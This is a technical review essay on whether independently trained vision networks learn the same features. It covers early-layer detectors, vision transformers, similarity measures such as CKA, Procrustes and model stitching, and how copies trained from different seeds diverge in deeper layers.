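# The limits of feature universality in deeper layers, vision transformers and adversarially trained vision networks

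## What the universality hypothesis claims and what would count against it

The universality hypothesis claims that artificial neural networks trained separately on similar data end up with the same internal parts. Researchers have tested it largely on networks that classify images, where people can often see what a part responds to, such as a curve or fur. The hypothesis has fairly good support in the early layers of these networks, but it is much less clear whether it holds in deeper layers, in newer designs or under other ways of training.

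An image network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's output. Each entry in that list is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given image is its activation. Weights set the strength of the connections between units, and training gradually changes the weights until the last layer gives the right class for most training images. A layer's activations over a set of images form a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit, which researchers call the layer's representation.

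A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest case, a single unit responds to that property. More generally, a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a fixed weighted sum of units that is large when the property is present. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a recognisable computation, such as combining curve detectors into a circle detector.

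### The early-layer evidence

The usual reference for the universality hypothesis is *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, though *Convergent Learning* (2015) had earlier named the idea convergent learning. *Zoom In* claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The last claim is universality. Olah and colleagues called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and their evidence for universality "anecdotal", because they had not yet put much work into comparing networks.

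That evidence came from convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN applies small filters, each a grid of weights a few positions wide, across the whole image. A unit in an early layer therefore depends on only a small area of the image. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so the area that affects a unit grows with depth.

Olah and colleagues found the same two families of units in four CNNs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Curve detectors each respond to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine texture borders a smooth region, such as the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. The researchers also saw a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of the more usual ImageNet.

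The careful work, though, covered only one network, InceptionV1. Its curve detectors respond to synthetic curves and only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. Their incoming weights form a readable algorithm, in which earlier curve detectors of similar orientation excite the unit at each point along the curve and those of opposing orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues set such weights by hand and obtained units that behaved much like the originals. For the other networks, the essay only shows matching units. The deep features it describes, such as a dog-head detector that works whichever way the head faces, also come only from InceptionV1. The claim that deep features recur across networks is therefore an extrapolation, and the essay leaves open whether the low-level cases are typical.

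It set a much higher standard for a proper demonstration, which would have to characterise several features, show that the same features form in many models, and show that the same weight structure connects them. Correlated activations are not enough, because a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector are importantly different features but would respond to many of the same photographs.

A follow-up article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), went some way towards this. It locates the detectors as individual units in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Factorising the incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 gave the same two components as in InceptionV1, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, placed on opposite sides. This is evidence about a circuit as well as a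 feature, but it still consists of chosen examples, with no estimate of how many of a layer's units have counterparts in other networks.

Support has since come from biology. Olah and colleagues had suggested that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a visual feature that biologists then discovered, and some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe mouse neurons whose receptive field has two parts. One part responds to many different crops of a preferred texture, and the other to a fixed pattern, usually of lower frequency. They note the close parallel with the artificial detectors. The match is not exact, because the mouse neurons also tolerate shifts in the texture. Primary visual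 cortex is also an early stage of vision, so the finding is little evidence about deep layers.

### What can differ between two networks

The smallest change is to the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Training one design with two different seeds produces two independent copies of the network.

A larger change is to use a different architecture, such as the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, so distant parts of the image can influence one another from the first layer on. Many ViTs add an extra token, called the class token, that collects information from the patch tokens for the final classification. Each layer adds its output to a running vector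 for every token. These running vectors are called the residual stream.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a ViT too, each tuned to a particular angle and together spanning the range of angles. The study extracted them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, so they are directions rather than single neurons. The same ViT has an early feature for L-shaped corners that responds when the corner fits inside the patch grid but not when it straddles several patches. A filter that slides across the image seems unlikely to behave this way, which suggests that architecture affects even simple features.

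Networks can also differ in how they are trained. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make an ordinary network misclassify it. Adversarial training alters each input, within a size limit ε, to cause as much error as possible, and trains the network to classify the altered input correctly. A network trained this way is called a robust model, to distinguish it from a standard one.

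### Strong and partial universality

Strong universality is the claim that networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits at every depth, whatever their seed, architecture or training method. Partial universality is the claim that only some features, layers or aspects of a network recur. The word "analogous" in *Zoom In* fits either claim.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) limits the strong claim to models trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques, and still finds evidence only for the weak form. Under this narrower claim, a defender could dismiss a difference between robust and standard models because their training techniques differ. That objection doesn't apply to differences between models that vary only in their random seed, so those differences are the cleanest test.

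Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, ran that test on networks small enough to reverse-engineer. The networks had to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example two reorderings of five objects, and output the result. They consistently learned one algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. But a group has several basic families of matrices that would work, and the random seed affected which families a network used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence against strong universality and for a weak version, in which networks share the underlying principle but implement it in somewhat arbitrary ways. The result shows that networks can share an algorithm and differ in its implementation, but because these were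 toy networks trained on an algebraic task, it doesn't show how often that happens in vision.

Researchers also disagree about what differences between networks mean. One defence of universality holds that good models all approach a single best representation of the world, so any differences between them are error or noise. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, call the universal claim premature. They argue that systems develop similar representations where their constraints (data, objective, architecture and senses) overlap, and differ, often usefully, where those constraints differ. The two views predict different patterns of variation. Random variation between seeds could be noise around an optimum, though it would still contradict the claim that the same features form regardless of seed. Noise would be a poor explanation for a consistent difference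 between ViTs and CNNs.

Whether features are universal affects how researchers should spend their effort in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Olah and colleagues imagined that, if the strongest form of universality held, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If universality were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and study each one separately. Chughtai and colleagues similarly argue that lessons from small models carry over to large ones only if the parts recur, and that otherwise effort should move to automated methods that work on the large models directly. Universality also matters for theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many networks should depend mainly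 on what those networks have in common, and should therefore be simpler to describe than any one of them. If universality is partial, some of these benefits remain, but researchers have to know which findings transfer.

### Five grades of sameness

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different things when they judge whether networks are the "same". A 2023 study of networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) reported that the networks had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the same networks and found that their internal activations form equivalent shapes, under certain conditions on how the networks encode the input numbers. Researchers use at least five kinds of comparison.

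| Grade | What has to match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same units | Each unit has a partner in the other network that responds to the same images | The order of the units |
| Same directions up to rotation | One rotation of the activation space carries the features of one network onto those of the other | Which units carry a feature |
| Same geometry of image similarities | Images that are close together in one network are close together in the other | Which features produce the similarities |
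| Same decodable information | Whatever a weighted sum of units can recover from one layer, a weighted sum can recover from the other | How far apart images lie |
| Same predictions | Both networks assign each image to the same class | Everything inside |

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, separate most of these by how flexible a mapping is needed to turn one network's activations into the other's: a reordering of units, a rotation or reflection, or any linear map. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, formalize the idea by defining two trained versions f and f′ of one model as nearly the same, up to a class of transformations H, if some h in H satisfies ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε, where ε is here the tolerated mismatch. Reorderings are a special case of rotations and reflections,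 which are a special case of linear maps, so a match under a stricter class is also a match under a looser one.

Matching directions and matching geometry are more closely related than the table suggests. If X is one layer's representation and R is a rotation, the similarities between images are the entries of XXᵀ, and rotating the representation doesn't change them because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, if two layers of equal width have identical similarity matrices, some rotation or reflection maps one to the other. But agreement between trained networks is practically always approximate, and a few strong features can then dominate the similarities, so that the geometry nearly matches even though many weaker features have no counterpart.

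Even networks with only two units in a layer can agree on one grade of universality and fail another. In network A, one unit's activation is c, the amount of curve in the image, and the other's is f, the amount of fur. In network B, the two activations are (c + f)/√2 and (c − f)/√2. The distance between any two images is the same as in A, and the next layer can recombine the activations to recover c and f, so the predictions can be identical too. But B has no curve unit. If curve and fur vary independently and by equal amounts, each of B's units has a correlation of only about 0.71 with A's curve unit. Network C has activations 10c and f. Its next layer can divide the curve weights by ten and predict exactly as A does, but the geometry differs because a step in curve moves an image ten times as far as an equal step in fur.

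Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved how far this freedom extends in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. If W₁ produces the hidden layer and W₂ maps it to the output, replacing them with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. In one demonstration, they chose weights that solved a classification task while the hidden representations of the items traced the outline of an elephant. Two networks can also share a hidden representation and compute different functions, because their readouts differ. But networks whose output has to withstand noise in the weights must use representations that reflect the task, so representations may vary much less in trained networks than the algebra permits.

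Gradient descent, the standard training method, sometimes produces a network that matches another's output but represents it differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, taking a pixel's coordinates as input and giving its colour as output. In one, the internal representation has the skull's left-right symmetry. Conventional training usually gives two uncorrelated but entangled pathways for the two sides. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives another reason why matching predictions are weak evidence of matching representations. Two classifiers may agree merely because the test images are easy, and may diverge on unfamiliar ones.

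How much a failure counts against universality therefore depends on the grade. Unmatched units alone do not refute even the strong form, because a feature may be a direction spread over many units. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over units that mostly detect dogs. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to that network's early layers and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies small language models, proposes restating the hypothesis so that two seeds share features if a rotation aligns their directions, even though the raw directions disagree. Features that no rotation could match would be a counterexample. So would shared features that are connected differently, since the hypothesis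 also covers circuits, but none of the five comparisons includes the weights.

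## How the similarity of two networks is measured

To compute any of the common measures, researchers show n images to both networks and record one layer of each. This gives two representations, X and Y, with p₁ and p₂ columns. They subtract each column's mean, so a constant offset in a unit makes no difference. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, so researchers must also decide how to turn each grid into columns. Kapoor and colleagues keep only the value at the centre of each grid, which leaves one column per filter and requires much less computation.

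### Mapping one layer onto the other

The strictest common measure is the permutation score. It pairs each unit in one layer with a different unit in the other, using the pairing that gives the highest average correlation, and the score is that average. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, express the same idea as a distance:

d = min over P of ‖X − YP‖

Here P ranges over permutation matrices, which only reorder columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two layers of N units allow N! pairings, but standard assignment algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The distance ignores only offsets, overall scale and the order of the units, so it tests whether two networks have the same units. The correlation version also ignores the scale of each unit.

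*Convergent Learning* compared one-to-one pairing with semi-matching, in which several units may share a partner. For most first-layer units the two methods chose the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse.

One-to-one pairing is impossible when the layers have different widths. Khosla and Williams's soft matching handles this case by letting units split their match between several partners:

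s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The entries of P are non-negative, each row sums to 1/p₁, and each column sums to 1/p₂. Every unit in a layer therefore carries the same total weight, all of which must be assigned to units in the other layer. This prevents a wide layer from scoring well merely because it offers more candidates, but units without a counterpart lower the score. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) addresses the case where only some units correspond.

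Orthogonal Procrustes is more permissive. It replaces the permutation with any rotation or reflection Q:

d = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

The last term uses the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. This second form also works for layers of unequal width. Rotations preserve every distance between images, so Procrustes tests whether two layers have the same geometry and, if they are equally wide, whether they have the same directions up to rotation.

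Researchers convert the Procrustes distance d into a similarity score in different ways, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Kapoor and colleagues report the correlation between the two layers after alignment. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) scales both representations to length 1 and reports (2 − d)/2. With this scaling, d cannot exceed √2, so even two completely uncorrelated layers score about 0.29.

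Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet. The original filters include clear edge detectors and the rotated ones show hardly any, yet Procrustes treats the two sets as equivalent because it ignores rotations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, defend ignoring rotations. They argue that the usual random initial weights favour no direction, so training on rotated activations would produce the same range of outcomes. Khosla and Williams reply that networks apply their nonlinear functions to each unit separately, which may well favour some axes over others.

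Linear regression goes further and allows any linear map B:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Linear regression measures similarity as the share of the variance in X that weighted sums of Y's units can reproduce. The score stays the same under any invertible linear change to Y, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it tests whether X and Y contain the same decodable information. It is asymmetric, since Y may predict X better than X predicts Y. Kapoor and colleagues average the two scores.

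A map this flexible can make the result meaningless. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same answer for every representation that has as many independent units as there are images. For instance, 10,000 independent units can reproduce any pattern of activations over 10,000 images, including random numbers. Kapoor and colleagues guard against this with five-fold cross-validation, fitting the map on most of the images and scoring it on the rest. Nelson and colleagues instead fit and score their maps on the models' own training data, which favours the more flexible maps.

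### Comparing similarities between images

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't look for a map at all. It computes how similar each pair of images is within each network, and then compares the two sets of similarities. In the linear version, which most researchers use, XXᵀ and YYᵀ hold the similarities, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when one reads each as a long list of numbers. This simplifies to

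CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and like Procrustes it tests for the same geometry. But it weights that geometry differently. Write uᵢ and vⱼ for the principal components of X and Y (the independent patterns of variation across images, in order of size), and λᵢ and μⱼ for the variance that each explains. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

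A component that explains ten times as much variance in both networks therefore counts a hundred times as much in the numerator. This weighting causes several of the faults researchers later found in the measure.

CKA became popular because it passed a simple check. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer CNN from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, they tested whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores invertible linear maps of both layers, found it at most 15.1% of the time. The check is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that copies of a network resemble each other layer by layer. This assumption is part of the universality hypothesis,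 so passing the check is not independent evidence for the hypothesis.

Nearest-neighbour overlap, or Jaccard similarity, looks at geometry locally. For each image i, let Nᵢ(X) be the k images closest to it in one network and Nᵢ(Y) the k closest in the other. The score is

J = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(X) ∩ Nᵢ(Y)| / |Nᵢ(X) ∪ Nᵢ(Y)|

Klabunde and colleagues use k = 10 and measure closeness by the angle between centred activations. If two networks share five of an image's ten nearest neighbours, their Jaccard score for that image is 5/15, or about 0.33, so a middling score can reflect considerable agreement. The score does not depend on rotation or uniform scaling of the activations, how far away the neighbours are, or how the more distant images are arranged.

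### One pair of networks, several answers

These measures can give very different results for the two-unit networks from the discussion of grades. Network A's curve and fur units, x₁ and x₂, are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Network B's units are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Pairing the units in their given order yields an average correlation of zero, because the correlation of −0.71 between x₂ and B's second unit cancels the 0.71 of the first pair. Swapping B's units raises the average to 0.71, the highest of any one-to-one pairing.

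The other measures give a perfect match because Y = XR, where R is a reflection with entries ±1/√2. Procrustes and regression both find R, and the Procrustes distance drops to zero. For CKA, XᵀX and YᵀY both equal nI, where I is the identity matrix, and YᵀX equals nRᵀ. Both nI and nRᵀ have length n√2, so CKA is 2n²/2n² = 1.

Network C, whose units are 10x₁ and x₂, gives a different pattern. The Procrustes figures in this table are 1 − d²/2, where d is the Procrustes distance between the two representations after each is scaled to length 1.

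| Measure | A against B (rotated) | A against C (one unit stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-to-one correlation | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 0.77 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | Usually below 1 |

Whether A and B share features therefore depends on the measure. The comparison with C also shows that the measures don't rank perfectly from strict to permissive when researchers report correlations, because the stretching changes the Procrustes and CKA scores but not the permutation score.

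*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes this dependence on the criterion in its definitions. It considers the probability that two runs with independent randomness meet a criterion Q, and it compares criteria by the transformations they ignore and by their tolerance, scale and evaluation protocol. It calls a criterion obstructed if this probability stays low across a range of changes to the learning conditions.

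### Model stitching

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, also compares two networks, by testing whether one can use the other's representation. It joins the bottom layers of one trained network to the top layers of the other through a small extra layer. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only the extra layer.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the cost of the join as a stitching penalty. Let r be the bottom part of one network, A the other network, A₍>ℓ₎ the part of A above layer ℓ, and L the test error. Then

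penalty = min over s of L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

where s is the stitching layer. For CNNs, they use a layer that mixes the filters' outputs at each position but can't move information between positions. A penalty of zero means that r serves the top of A as well as A's own bottom layers do. The penalty can be negative, and in some cases it was: lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network that had seen only 10,000.

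In their most striking result, Bansal and colleagues joined networks that shared an architecture but had been trained very differently. They connected the lower layers of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels to the top of a ResNet-50 trained with labels, and this worked at every depth they tested. They describe this as no drop in performance, although in their summary they allow for up to 5% error. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy never exceeded 3%, while CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Networks that differed only in their random seed could also be joined with little loss of accuracy.

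The stitching layer might learn the task itself. A control test for this, with an untrained network at the bottom, gave a high penalty, especially for joins in later layers. Stitching can also fail for trained networks. When the bottom network had learned only to tell animals from objects, the first half of its layers worked in a ten-class network about as well as that network's own layers, but its later layers did not.

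Bansal and colleagues conclude that networks which can be stitched together have "essentially equivalent internal representations". I think this is too strong if it means that they have the same features. The stitching layer is a linear map, so it can convert A's units into B's or C's exactly, and networks can be joined perfectly even when their permutation score is 0.71. The layer can also discard information. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random units to a representation would lower its CKA but not affect stitching, because the layer can ignore them. They count this as an advantage, and it is one for judging whether a representation is useful. But the layer would also ignore 1,000 meaningful features if the top network did not use them. The training objective depends only on the final answers, so the stitched activations need not resemble those that the top network originally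 received.

If stitching succeeds, the bottom network holds the information that the top network needs, in a form that a simple layer can translate. This is close to the "same decodable information" grade, but it covers only information relevant to the task. A stricter version could restrict the stitching layer to permutations, which would test whether individual units match. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) begins to connect stitching and CKA mathematically by relating properties of stitching to kernel alignment, on which CKA is based.

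### Faults of CKA and proposed corrections

Much of the evidence about universality in vision networks uses CKA, so its faults affect how far one can trust that evidence.

A few images can dominate the CKA score. Earlier work had found that very deep or wide networks contain long blocks of layers that CKA rates as nearly identical. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images that produce unusually large activations. In one 164-layer network, these images all had blue backgrounds, while in a copy trained from a different seed they had white ones. When one component explains nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA reduces to the squared alignment of the two layers' first components, (u₁·v₁)², and the rest of the representation has almost no effect on the score. Two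 layers in one network can then look the same because both respond strongly to blue, and two copies can look unrelated because one responds to blue and the other to white.

The simplest correction is to leave the dominant images out of the comparison. Removing the top 10% eliminated the blocks in all three training runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, and removing 1% was enough in one of them. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the effect.

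Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how severe the problem can be. Take two identical representations of n images and move a single image x further and further away in one of them. CKA then approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D

where D is the effective number of dimensions over which the variance spreads. For 10,000 images, an x of typical length and D = 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though 9,999 images have not moved at all.

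Similarity among the input images inflates CKA in early layers. Two photographs with similar pixels will probably produce similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network, whatever it has learned. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. CKA between their first layers was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, though these two should have been far more similar.

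Their correction removes the part of each network's similarity matrix K that the input can explain. If K⁰ holds the similarities between the raw images, they compute

dK = K − αK⁰

with α chosen by least squares, discard any negative eigenvalues so that the result is still a valid similarity matrix, and apply CKA as usual. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified every pair, while ordinary CKA identified 0% or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. The deeper layers may have had little in common because the networks had learned different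 classes, or the measure may have been too weak to detect what they shared. The main consequence for universality is that uncorrected CKA probably overstates how much of the similarity between early layers comes from learning, and so may also exaggerate how much similarity declines with depth.

CKA can also be high when behaviour differs. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They measured how many they had to delete before each measure showed a larger difference than it does between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing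 gives 50%. Procrustes passed it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. Ding and colleagues suggest Procrustes as the steadier measure because it gives less weight to the largest components.

CKA can also understate how similar two networks are. Davari and colleagues showed that moving the representations of a group of images can lower CKA sharply, even though the same linear classifier still separates the images with the same margin. They also altered trained networks to raise or lower CKA without much effect on the networks' outputs.

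Switching to Procrustes only partly solves the problem, at least for vision. Klabunde and colleagues compared ImageNet models separately on images where their predictions agreed and where they disagreed. The global measures, including Procrustes, gave higher similarity scores on the images where the models disagreed. Only nearest-neighbour overlap was slightly lower there, which is a good reason to report a local measure alongside a global one. In Ding and colleagues' own image tests, Procrustes and CKA tracked classifier accuracy about equally well. Neither could predict which of 100 CNNs, identical except for their seeds, would perform differently on corrupted images, with average rank correlations of 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

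## How independently trained copies diverge with depth

The measured similarity between copies of a network that differ only in their random seed is high in early layers and lower in deep layers, though still well above chance. This decline refutes strong universality if the copies' deep layers really contain different features, but it doesn't settle the question if it comes from how researchers measure similarity.

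### Early comparisons

In *Convergent Learning*, Yixuan Li and colleagues trained four copies of AlexNet on ImageNet. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The copies' accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The researchers paired each unit with the unit it correlated with most strongly in the same layer of another copy, a method called semi-matching.

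Every convolutional layer had some units with nearly perfect counterparts and others with none. The share of units without any match above a correlation of 0.5 rose from 17% in the first layer to 37% in the second, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A unit can lack a partner even when the other copy represents the same feature. For example, one network might use six units to cover the variation in human faces and another five, leaving one unit unmatched. To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other copy's units, with a penalty for using many of them. A few units were enough in the first two layers, averaging 4.7 in the first and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. They couldn't tell whether the features were unique to each network or the fitting had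 gone wrong.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for matching sets of units. Two sets match if the activation vector of each unit in either set can be approximated by a weighted sum of those in the other, with an error at most ε times the vector's length, where ε is a tolerance that the researchers choose. They compared copies of VGG and ResNet networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and calculated what share of a layer's units belonged to the largest matching pair of sets. The share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Small matching sets were rare even near the input and the output.

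Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their measure might be at fault, and it is strict. With ε = 0.5, the weighted sum has to account for at least 75% of a unit's squared activation, so a unit that the other copy reproduces to 70% counts as unmatched. Unmatched units also drop out of the sets, so they can't help reproduce the remaining ones.

A year later, results using CKA were much more favourable to universality. Kornblith and colleagues found that copies of a small CNN were more similar to each other when their layers were wider, with CKA approaching 1, and that early layers reached this level at smaller widths than later ones. They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, and much more similar to each other than to those of an untrained network, but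 the later layers were not.

These results conflict less than they seem to. CKA mainly reflects a layer's largest components, and Kornblith and colleagues found that two copies shared the largest components but agreed in far fewer dimensions than the layer had. Two copies can therefore have a high CKA because they share a few large patterns of variation, yet have almost no matching sets of units because most individual units also carry smaller patterns that the other copy lacks.

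### The decline on three measures

Kapoor and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks from different seeds, for 80 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-100. They compared each convolutional layer with its counterpart using linear regression, Procrustes and the permutation score, and reported all three as correlations after alignment.

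Similarity was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth in all four architectures and on all three measures. Kapoor and colleagues reported similarity above 0.5 in the deeper layers, but that can't include the permutation score. In the ImageNet networks, the lowest permutation score in any layer was between 0.20 and 0.29, depending on the architecture. Even a correlation of 0.5 means one layer accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other, so two deep layers can agree well above chance and still differ in most of what they represent.

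Regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes. If deep layers held the same features at different strengths, like networks A and C in the earlier example, regression should have scored much higher, because it can undo the stretching and Procrustes cannot. The small gap suggests that each copy's deep layers contain some information that no weighted sum of the other copy's units recovers. That is a bigger problem for strong universality than a failure to match single units, although in CNNs the units do match better than they would after a random rotation.

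Untrained networks give a baseline for how much agreement comes from the architecture and the images alone. Training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. Similarity in the first convolutional layers hardly changed, and in some cases it fell slightly. These layers apply a nearly linear transformation to the image even with random weights, so they align well before training.

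These percentages imply that the decline with depth is partly a property of untrained networks. If early layers scored 0.9 after training and deep layers 0.6, for example, their untrained scores would have been about 0.37 and 0.10, and training would have added roughly 0.5 to each. Whatever the true scores, the larger proportional gain in deep layers means that training narrows the relative gap between early and deep layers. Most of the agreement in deep layers is therefore learned. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained networks share dimensions far above chance, so some agreement exists without training.

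Kapoor and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of another and found that the best match was usually at a similar depth. This held under both Procrustes and soft matching, and even between different architectures. The result is evidence against the possibility that the copies develop the same representations at different depths, with layer 12 of one corresponding to layer 14 of the other, for example.

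Kapoor and colleagues also found the decline in two ResNet50 networks trained without labels. These networks used Momentum Contrast (MoCo), a self-supervised method in which a network learns to match two altered versions of the same image. The decline also appeared in copies of ViT-B/16, a ViT with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For the ViTs they compared only the class token and trained for only 25 epochs, so the result doesn't show how the patch tokens behave or whether longer training would make a difference. In brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, agreement between people similarly fell from the primary visual cortex to higher visual areas.

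### When the agreement develops

Kapoor and colleagues also compared networks after each of the first ten epochs. Most of the increase in Procrustes similarity came in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. They saw the same early jump when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, so the networks were already moving towards something like their final representation, rather than just passing through the same stages at the same time.

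Kapoor and colleagues see this as a challenge to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it are more likely to resemble one another. If this were the main cause of agreement, similarity should keep rising as the networks get better at the task. The researchers attribute the agreement mostly to the statistics of the images, the architecture and the early dynamics of training.

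The timing alone doesn't establish this. A supervised network learns from labels from its first batch of images, and one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million images, so the task has plenty of time to shape the representation. The MoCo networks provide better evidence because they show the same early rise without labels. But MoCo has its own training task, which may constrain the network just as much. The researchers also didn't measure when within the first epoch the similarity appears, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes.

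*Contravariance Theory* (2026) puts the contravariance principle in mathematical form. It precisely defines task difficulty and the set of solutions, and proves that in networks with certain common nonlinearities, a linear map relates the minimal solutions of a hard task to one another. Because the theorem covers only minimal solutions, and image classifiers usually have far more units than they need, it may have little relevance to the copies that Kapoor and colleagues compared.

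Further training can make copies less alike. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer CNN, on CIFAR-10. They varied only the initial weights and kept everything else the same, including the order of the training images. For each layer of each copy, they measured the distance between the layer's responses to every pair of 1,000 test images. They defined the consistency of two copies as the squared correlation between their distances. In the final layer, consistency was high after the first epoch, then fell, and was fairly stable from about the fiftieth.

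Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 during training, and Mehrer and colleagues conclude that training on the task increases individual differences. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since any two quantities that move in opposite directions during training would have a strong negative correlation. But the copies clearly did not become more consistent as their accuracy improved.

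*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a related result for pairs of networks with different training histories. After 10,000 further updates under common conditions, average accuracy was 98.6% in one group and 98.5% in the other, and paired networks disagreed on only 2.7% of predictions. Yet the study's measure of how training history affected the networks' representations was 0.15, clearly above zero. Networks that perform almost equally well can evidently keep internal differences from earlier in training.

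### Agreement on altered images

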